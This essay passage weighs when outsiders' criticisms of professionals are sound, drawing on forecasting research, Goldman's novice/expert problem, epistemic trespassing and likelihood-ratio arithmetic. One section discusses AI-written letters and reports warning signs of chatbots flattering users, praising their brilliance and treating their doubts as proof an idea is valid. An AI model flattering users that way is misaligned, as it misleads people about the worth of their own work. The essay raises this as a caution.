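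Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. It develops only when the surroundings are regular enough to offer reliable cues and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building gives signs that it is about to collapse, and the commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Share prices offer no such cues, because a price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A trader can therefore pick shares for 30 years without becoming skilled at it.

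An environment with regular patterns can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, for example, a good player loses many hands but wins more over time than a poor one.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. His hunches kept coming true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease.

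Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to dismissing outsiders, though that was not their subject. A mathematician who rejects a proof can look for the mistake and find it. A paediatrician who tells a mother that her neighbours' illnesses are unrelated may never hear what happened next, and an editor who leaves a letter unanswered almost certainly won't. Years of dismissing outsiders with so little feedback could make professionals more confident in doing it without making them any better at it.

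This applies only when professionals judge a criticism by intuition. A professional who can say exactly what is wrong with it, so that others can check, doesn't need good intuition.

### Good at one task and poor at the next

Some occupations meet the two conditions much better than others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reviewed research on how well experienced professionals perform. Kahneman and Klein report that he found skill in astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, test pilots, chess masters, insurance analysts, and livestock, soil and grain judges. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, intelligence analysts, university admissions officers and people who choose new staff. Most of the second group have to predict what other people will do.

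The lists rate professionals' judgement but do not compare it with outsiders' judgement. A psychiatrist may be poor at predicting which patients will become violent and still know far more than a layperson about what a drug does.

Nurses, doctors and auditors appear on both lists. Auditors, for example, seem better at checking what customers owe a company than at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, with real expertise in some tasks and little in others.

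The accuracy of weather forecasters can vary widely with what they are predicting. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, forecasts of the day's highest and lowest temperatures in one study had a correlation of 0.96 with what happened, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for rain and snow was a little over 0.7. In a separate study, seven meteorologists judged the chance of hail from radar scans, and the correlation was 0.43.

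Belonging to a reliable profession is weaker evidence of expertise on a particular question than it seems. Infection control specialists, for example, knew a great deal about handwashing but much less about how particles float. Kahneman and Klein add that both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the professionals' expertise ends.

### Simple formulas against clinicians

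When professionals judge people, a simple formula often does at least as well. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Each compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula, on questions such as whether a patient would attempt suicide or how long a psychiatric patient would stay in hospital. The formula did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with little difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage for statistical methods.

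In a 1970 experiment, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician, giving each part of the test the weight that the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it treated identical cases identically, which people don't always do.

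An outsider who says a formula would do a job better is therefore making one of the stronger kinds of criticism, even though it sounds naive to a clinician who has spent an hour with the patient. But the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein blame the difficulty of the predictions more than any failing of the clinicians. Building a formula takes records of many similar cases and someone who knows which facts to include. None of these studies shows that a layperson would judge a patient better than a psychiatrist.

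### Forecasting politics and AI

Political experts have the worst reputation for judgement of any professionals, largely because of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over almost 20 years he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts gave a probability for each. The economist Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock scored the answers in two ways. Calibration measures whether things a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who gives each outcome a probability of one third, when each happens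 a third of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

Accounts of Tetlock's results differ on who forecast as well as the experts. Kahneman and Klein say that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, says that the people who matched the experts were sophisticated professionals, and that the experts beat undergraduates. If CXO Advisory is right, the study shows that specialising adds little to a good general knowledge of politics, not that the general public forecasts as well as experts. In a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins likewise concludes that experts are bad at forecasting but others are worse, and that simple algorithms beat them all.

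Bryan Caplan, who had argued that economists know better than the public, admitted on Econlib (2005) that readers could easily take Tetlock's work as a refutation of his own. He later pointed out that anyone would struggle to beat random guessing on Tetlock's questions. This is a reasonable defence, because economists can be poor at predicting growth five years ahead and still be right about how much the country spends on foreign aid.

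Tetlock and colleagues are also cautious about the study because the experts were anonymous and had no reason to do their best. Participants in a later tournament did have a reason. From 2011 to 2013, the American intelligence agencies paid five research teams to compete on more than 200 questions, on subjects including oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and who would govern Zimbabwe. The score was the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower was better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't.

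Tetlock's team won the forecasting tournament. Each year it put its best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. If they had just been lucky, they would have done worse the following year, but they didn't. Nobody could have been a specialist in most of the tournament's subjects, so a record of accurate forecasts seems to be a better guide than credentials on questions like these. But these questions were easier than the long-term ones Tetlock had studied earlier, which Kahneman and Klein think nobody could answer.

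Artificial intelligence is a recent exception in which insiders forecast more accurately than outsiders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

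Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94% by September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

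Superforecasters may have gone wrong for a similar reason. CXO Advisory reports that people in Tetlock's study generally expected too much change. Forecasters who learn to correct for this in politics will do badly in a field that is changing unusually fast, where insiders have more reason to expect the change to continue.

The insiders were still wrong, despite their advantage. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and a mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Todd's comparison also covers only one field over a short and unusually fast period, so anyone who expected rapid progress looks accurate, whatever their reasons.

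Company leaders profit when people believe in rapid progress, so Shaw would have trusted them least, but they were only a little off.

### Sure of the wrong answer

Professionals can be confident even when they are wrong. In a study summarised by the John Templeton Foundation, Han and Dunning gave a quiz to non-experts and to experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The experts were less overconfident on average, but only because they got more answers right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts were when they were wrong.

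A professional who is wrong about an outsider will therefore probably sound as sure as one who is right. Dunning also found that learning a subject can make it harder for people to tell what they know from what they don't. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), he describes asking students who had just taken a course in psychology and law about concepts that he and his colleagues had invented. Eighty-three per cent claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class.

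One course doesn't give people much expertise, though. In a 2024 article in OBHDP, a journal on decision-making, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning propose that people who truly know more about a topic are less likely to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. This may be compatible with Han and Dunning's results, since an expert can recognise an invented term and still be too sure of a wrong answer about a real one.

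Dunning also has evidence that favours the professionals. He and his colleagues showed people scientific statements, such as a comparison of the calories in pure alcohol and fat, some of which had been reversed to make them false. People tended to believe whatever they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but much better at rejecting false ones. If the same holds within a profession, its members should be good at spotting an outsider's false claim about established facts.

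### Where outsiders most often have a point

Outsiders do better on some kinds of question than on others. The seven cases can't give a rate for each kind, but they suggest why professionals are weaker on some kinds.

Professional training doesn't settle questions of value, such as whether to experiment on animals or which side effects a patient should accept. Outsiders go wrong when they treat their values as evidence for a factual claim. A parent may reasonably object to compulsory vaccination, but that objection is not evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

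Outsiders also tend to be right about the circumstances they live and work in. A hill farmer meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition well, because he learns every year whether he left enough grass in the valley. The scientists who advised him had never had that feedback. An adviser who has taken hundreds of benefits claims through the same tribunal also meets the conditions well. But the farmers' experience of sheep did not help them tell whether the caesium came from Chernobyl or Sellafield.

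When a field borrows a method from another, its own members may be outsiders to that method, as psychologists were when they used Lorenz's equations. Researchers can also make mistakes when they work in another field, as when a chemist's group tried epidemiology and overstated the effect of masks.

Unstated assumptions are harder for professionals to notice because their colleagues share them. Economists assumed that the government would return the money from a carbon tax, and people who distrusted the government noticed that assumption. Most assumptions that outsiders question probably have a good defence, since professionals have usually thought about them for years. But the ministry's three-week ban on moving lambs relied on measurements from lowland soils, and a farmer could ask where the measurements came from without knowing any chemistry.

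## How to tell sound outside criticism from confident error

Anyone who reads about a dispute between a profession and its critics has to judge between people who know more about the subject. Jurors have the same problem when two engineers give different explanations for a bridge collapse, because the jurors can't check the calculations.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could tell which side of a dispute to trust without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of each side, what each side stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

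### Five kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, and the first probably knows more. However, practice at debating gives the same impression, and Goldman warns about polished speakers and well-coached witnesses. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine any genuine expert who isn't also good at debating.

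A novice can more easily find out whether other experts agree, since journalists often report this. But agreement is much weaker evidence if the experts took their opinion from one another, and a novice can rarely tell whether they did.

Degrees, posts and prizes show a reader what qualified people think of an expert only if the reader trusts the people who award them. In a long dispute, there are usually people with such credentials on both sides. Levy notes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

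Information about financial interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader would be unwise to ignore this gap, though bias may not explain all of it, since companies may choose to study their more promising drugs.

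However, nearly everyone in a long dispute has something to gain. Climate scientists need grants and enjoy prestige, as climate sceptics often point out. A better clue is an expert who reaches a conclusion their own side won't like. Economists measured the damage from Chinese imports, for example, although most economists favoured free trade. Sandman (2017), a consultant on risk communication, advises anyone who wants to convince sceptics to pick an expert who leans the other way.

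Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000 most people couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

Levy replies that if a car mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, you know the mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but you still don't know whether you needed new ones. Sometimes even experts can't agree on what happened. Some studies link the 2008 recession to many extra deaths from suicide and cancer, but others find that total deaths tend to fall during recessions. A novice therefore has little hope of judging which economists and epidemiologists were right about COVID-19 lockdowns.

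Levy concludes that Goldman's kinds of evidence fail when people most need them. If looking up a track record could settle a dispute, somebody would already have settled it. In the disputes that last, both sides have credentials, plausible answers and complaints about the other side's motives. Levy thinks people mostly use Goldman's kinds of evidence to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will probably continue to.

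This is persuasive about climate change, but less so about narrower disputes. Several of those have depended on a point that a novice could check, such as who was paying Andrew Wakefield or whether William Wells's papers contained the 5-micron boundary. Points like these seldom settle a whole dispute, but a reader who can't follow the main argument can still look for them.

### When ten experts count as one

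Counting experts works only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a sign appears with sound claims than with unsound ones, shows why.

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones, so that an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a claim started out as likely to be true as false, one endorsement raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An endorsement from a second expert who studied the question separately multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Ten such endorsements raise the odds to more than a million to one.

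But suppose the other nine only repeat what the first one said. They would have said the same even if the first expert had been wrong, so their agreement is just as common with false claims as with true ones. Each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 80%.

Goldman shows that partial copying can be as worthless as complete copying. If a colleague is 40% likely to agree with the first expert whether that expert is right or wrong, the colleague's agreement adds no evidence. It adds weight if the colleague can notice the first expert's mistakes, for example by reading the reasons and looking for objections before agreeing.

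Sandman observes that most expert opinion is second-hand, and that experts who haven't read the key studies rely on what other experts say about them. The positivity ratio's many citations, for example, are weak evidence that many people had checked the mathematics. Critics copy one another too. If a million people believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism because of Wakefield's paper, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence from his study of 12 children.

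Not all reliance on colleagues is copying. Levy points out that a biologist properly relies on the theory of evolution without testing it, and that judging how much reliance is too much takes expertise. A novice can more easily ask how many separate sets of data support the agreement. For example, the two large Danish studies of MMR and autism followed different children and reached almost the same result.

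### Should experts stay in their own field?

Some of the most confident outsiders are experts in something else. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and accused doctors of fraud when studies found otherwise.

Ballantyne thinks less obvious trespassing is common, because many questions belong to several fields. To explain the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need evidence and skills from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Someone trained in only one of these fields who holds a confident opinion about the extinction is relying on only some of the evidence and skills needed to explain it.

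He considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, but a person who doesn't know the field is badly placed to judge that. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, but then the trespasser should be able to explain why everyone else is still arguing.

Skills from one field don't always carry over to another, so they don't by themselves show that an outsider's criticism is sound. They can carry over between very similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the target's depth changed. But a study in Brazil found that children who could do arithmetic while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar problems on paper at school. People can also apply skills to problems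 where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

Ballantyne concludes that experts who venture into another field should either learn it or stop being confident about questions it shares with their own. They may still investigate those questions, preferably with a colleague from the other field who can point out their mistakes.

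Another philosopher, Jamie Watson, replied that experts are often right to make judgments in a neighbouring field, because fields overlap. For example, a blood specialist can reasonably reject a cancer specialist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant if the patient can't absorb enough food to be fit for one. Levy agrees that experts may question the conclusions of a closely related field, but objects when they try to settle a matter there by assessing the evidence themselves.

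The economist Noah Smith objected more strongly in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser for writing about religion. Smith asks why philosophers should own that subject, rather than clergy or sociologists. He thinks that a group can squat on a subject by agreeing to call one another experts. He accuses one school of American macroeconomists of keeping its influence for decades with models that bore little resemblance to reality. Other economists had been refuting the models for years, but the school lost its standing only when critics took the case to the public.

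Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. He cites research in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups than for itself. Smith also credits the writer Zeynep Tufekci with helping to overturn official advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

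Ballantyne and Smith disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Ballantyne allows outsiders to propose ideas, as the roofers and skaters did, and a novel idea can easily be wrong. Both men also chose their examples, and since Ballantyne's trespassers were mostly wrong and Smith's mostly right, neither set shows how trespassers usually do. A reader can judge a critic better by asking which step is in dispute and whether the critic's skills apply to it. Alan Sokal could see, without any special knowledge of emotions, that Losada had no reason to apply the Lorenz equations to them.

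### Deferring to experts or examining their incentives

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, argued in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* that on most questions you should adopt the view that an ideal consensus of experts would hold, and pay almost no attention to which arguments you find convincing. He reasoned that your own judgment is one opinion among many, usually a less informed one, and that giving it extra weight because it is yours will make you less accurate on average. He says you can still work out what you think and say so in discussion, as long as you keep it separate from what you believe after taking everyone else's views into account.

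Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* that you should first ask whether anyone would gain by correcting a mistake. You can't expect to notice that a large company's shares are too cheap, because people who could tell would buy them until the price rose. But the officials who ran Japan's central bank lost nothing personally if their policy was too tight. He therefore didn't think it absurd to side with the economists who criticised that policy.

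The dispute over the airborne spread of COVID-19 is a good test of both approaches, because some outsiders were right and others were badly wrong. In July 2020, a reader who followed Lewis would have found the WHO and many infection control specialists attributing spread mainly to droplets, and might have concluded that the virus was probably not airborne. But the result depends on who counts as an expert. A reader who included scientists who study floating particles would have found the experts divided and treated the question as open. That would have been more accurate than the WHO's position, and enough to justify better ventilation. Lewis's approach would also have given a reader good reason to doubt the chemist Michael Levitt's forecast that the American epidemic was almost over.

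Yudkowsky's question would have given the reader a reason to doubt the WHO, because changing its position would embarrass it and cost governments money. But governments also had a reason to defend the lockdowns they had ordered, which could have made Levitt seem more believable. Incentives can show that a field might be wrong, but not which of its critics is right. For example, vaccine makers profit from vaccines, but Wakefield was taking money from a lawyer who was suing them.

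Lewis's approach is therefore the better default for deciding what to believe, while Yudkowsky's question helps a reader decide which claims to examine more closely. The reader then needs some way to tell sound critics like Morawska from mistaken ones like Levitt.

### Signs a reader can check

Answering the questions in this table requires little or no training in the field. The examples come from disputes whose outcome is known, which probably makes the signs look more reliable than they are.

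| Does the critic... | Someone who did | Someone who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| state the field's view so that its members would accept it? | Nick Brown, who followed the derivation of 2.9013 before attacking it | Trisectors who think "impossible" means that nobody has managed it yet |
| make a claim that could turn out to be false? | Marjorie Rice, whose pentagons either tiled the plane or didn't | George Combe, who said Hamilton's measurements didn't matter to phrenology |
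| know what others have done? | Mark Harrington, who compiled a glossary of AIDS research | Kevin Barreto, who announced a solution to a problem that Erdős had settled in 1977 |
| take the claim to people who can check it? | David Smith, who wrote to Craig Kaplan about the hat | People who send physics breakthroughs to a journalist |
| correct mistakes? | Barreto, who admitted that one and asked others to search more carefully | Wakefield, who did not join the ten authors who withdrew the suggestion about MMR |
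| explain why insiders missed the point? | Randall and colleagues, who traced the 5-micron figure to lung research | People who say that all vaccine researchers are hiding the truth |

The journalist in the table is Matt von Hippel, a former particle physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons. After he wrote about AI and physics in 2026, strangers began sending him discoveries they had made with AI. He replied in a post titled *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*. He explained that the only people who can evaluate a good idea in physics are the few who write papers on the subject. Someone who reads those papers knows whom to contact, so someone who writes to him instead probably hasn't read them.

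His argument is sound for a field such as particle physics, but it would have failed with Rice, who sent her pentagon tilings to a magazine columnist. Her claim was easy to check, and the columnist knew whom to ask. Writing to the wrong person is stronger evidence against a claim that takes years of reading to understand.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, tells people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot to state a specific hypothesis, say in advance what result would refute it, and run the experiment. Commenters objected that plenty of good science doesn't work this way, since researchers also make observations, build equipment and explain existing results. One commenter suggested asking instead whether the person knows the current state of the field, or could at least learn any missing part without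 help.

Even work without an experiment can usually be written so that others can find mistakes in it. Randall and colleagues ran no experiment, but anyone can look up the papers they cited.

One sign of a sound critic is that, after making a mistake, they ask what was wrong with the reasoning behind it instead of only changing the number. The law professor Richard Epstein raised his forecast of American COVID-19 deaths tenfold, and it was still far too low.

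An outsider's explanation of why insiders missed something is weak evidence that the outsider is right unless readers can check it. Anyone can call the experts in any field corrupt or closed-minded. "Psychologists rarely study differential equations" is a better explanation of why psychologists missed an error in them, because it is easy to confirm and accounts for that particular mistake.

These signs suit critics who claim to have discovered something, but could be unfair to people reporting what they have seen. The Cumbrian farmers hadn't read the literature on caesium and were unlikely to know which soil chemist to contact. With people like them, it is better to ask how often they have seen what they describe and whether others can go and see it.

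### What fluent AI writing has changed

A letter that used a field's vocabulary correctly and summarised its main papers used to suggest that its author had spent months studying the field. An AI model can now write such a letter in minutes, along with an accurate statement of the field's view, a plausible account of why the experts missed the point and the names of the right specialists. It can also quickly draft a reply to every objection, which weakens Goldman's test of who has an answer to everything, at least in writing.

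A bibliography is now weaker evidence that an author has read anything, so even a full set of real references now does little to support a paper. An invented reference is strong evidence against one. Meiklejohn's *Science at LLM Speed* describes how the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, an AI conference, screened papers for references that don't exist. It rejected every paper with a confirmed case before normal peer review. Confirming the cases took a lot of work because the software also flagged real references, some with translated titles.

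Some signs of sound work have held up better against AI. AI can't make a false prediction come true, and a program that checks formal proofs applies the same rules whoever wrote them. An author's answers in conversation are also still useful evidence. In the comments on Retraction Watch's report about Brandon Yates, the composer who published a physics paper, one reader suggested that he could dispel doubts by giving a talk to experts and taking questions. An academic in a similar field replied that nobody had time to invite him, and that many scientists can't defend their work in person either.

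Chatbots can also mislead the critics themselves. Eggsyntax lists warning signs, such as a long conversation in which the chatbot praises the user's brilliance or treats the user's doubts as proof that the idea is valid. Eggsyntax recommends giving the work to a different model with no memory of the conversation, without saying whose work it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give its answer. Liam Price, who helped solve Erdős Problem 1196, does something similar but still looks for mathematicians to check the result, since a second model can also be wrong. Eggsyntax adds that using AI is no reason in itself to dismiss an idea, and Price's results support that.

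### From one in 100 to one in three

Likelihood ratios show how much a few signs can change a reader's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people write to a specialist claiming that the field has made a mistake, and that the base rate of correct claims is 1 in 100, so 20 people are right and 1,980 are wrong.

An accurate statement of the field's view appears in half of the sound letters and a tenth of the unsound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 5. A claim that the specialist can test appears in half of the sound letters and a twentieth of the unsound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

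Ten sound letters and 198 unsound ones state the field's view accurately. If the two signs are independent, five of those sound letters and about ten of the unsound ones also make a testable claim. That leaves the specialist with about 15 letters, a third of them sound. A shorter method is to multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 5 for the first sign and by 10 for the second, which gives 50 to 99, or about 34%.

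Independence matters here for the same reason it does with experts. If every letter that stated the field's view accurately also made a testable claim, checking for a testable claim would add nothing, and only about 1 in 21 of the remaining letters would be right.

AI writing lowers the figure too. If half of the unsound writers can now get an accurate summary from a chatbot, the likelihood ratio of that sign, which was 5, falls to 1, and only about 1 in 11 of the letters with both signs is right. A higher base rate raises the figure. Google DeepMind found that 6.5% of its AI-written solutions to Erdős problems were right. If the same share of all the letters were right and the two signs kept their original likelihood ratios, a letter with both signs would have about a 78% chance of being right.

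A one-in-three chance that a critic is right is a good reason to read the letter, but not enough to believe it. If checking a letter for the signs takes two minutes and reading it properly takes two hours, the specialist can read only the letters that show the signs, spend about 97 hours, and find five sound criticisms. To find all 20, the specialist would have to read every letter properly, which would take 4,000 hours.

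The specialist has therefore missed 15 sound letters. Among the letters that lack one or both signs, about 1 in 130 is right, compared with 1 in 100 before the test, so failing it hardly counts against a letter. The specialist can leave such a letter unread because most letters are wrong and time is short, but has no grounds for saying that its author misunderstands the field.

### What professionals owe a critic who passes

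A critic who shows several of these signs deserves a careful reading from someone able to judge the point. The reply should name the step that seems to fail, as Terence Tao's reply to Wouter van Doorn did, so that the critic can respond if the reply is mistaken.

Professionals may also have to do some translating, as Doris Schattschneider did with Marjorie Rice's notation, because a critic who never trained in the field may well describe a real finding in an unfamiliar way.

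If the critic is right, the profession should correct the record promptly and say who found the mistake. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper six years after Brian Deer raised concerns with the journal, and until then parents could still cite it as a published study.

These duties don't require professionals to invite critics to give talks, answer the same claim repeatedly or pretend to be undecided. A specialist with 15 promising letters may have time for only three. Journals and professional societies can share the work by giving critics a place to post claims and anyone qualified a chance to reply, as Thomas Bloom's website does for the Erdős problems.

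People directly affected may never write, or may write a letter that fails every test. Few of the Cumbrian farmers spoke up in public. Agencies can't wait for people like them to supply references, but they can ask them about a plan before carrying it out, record what those people expect to go wrong, and check afterwards whether it did.
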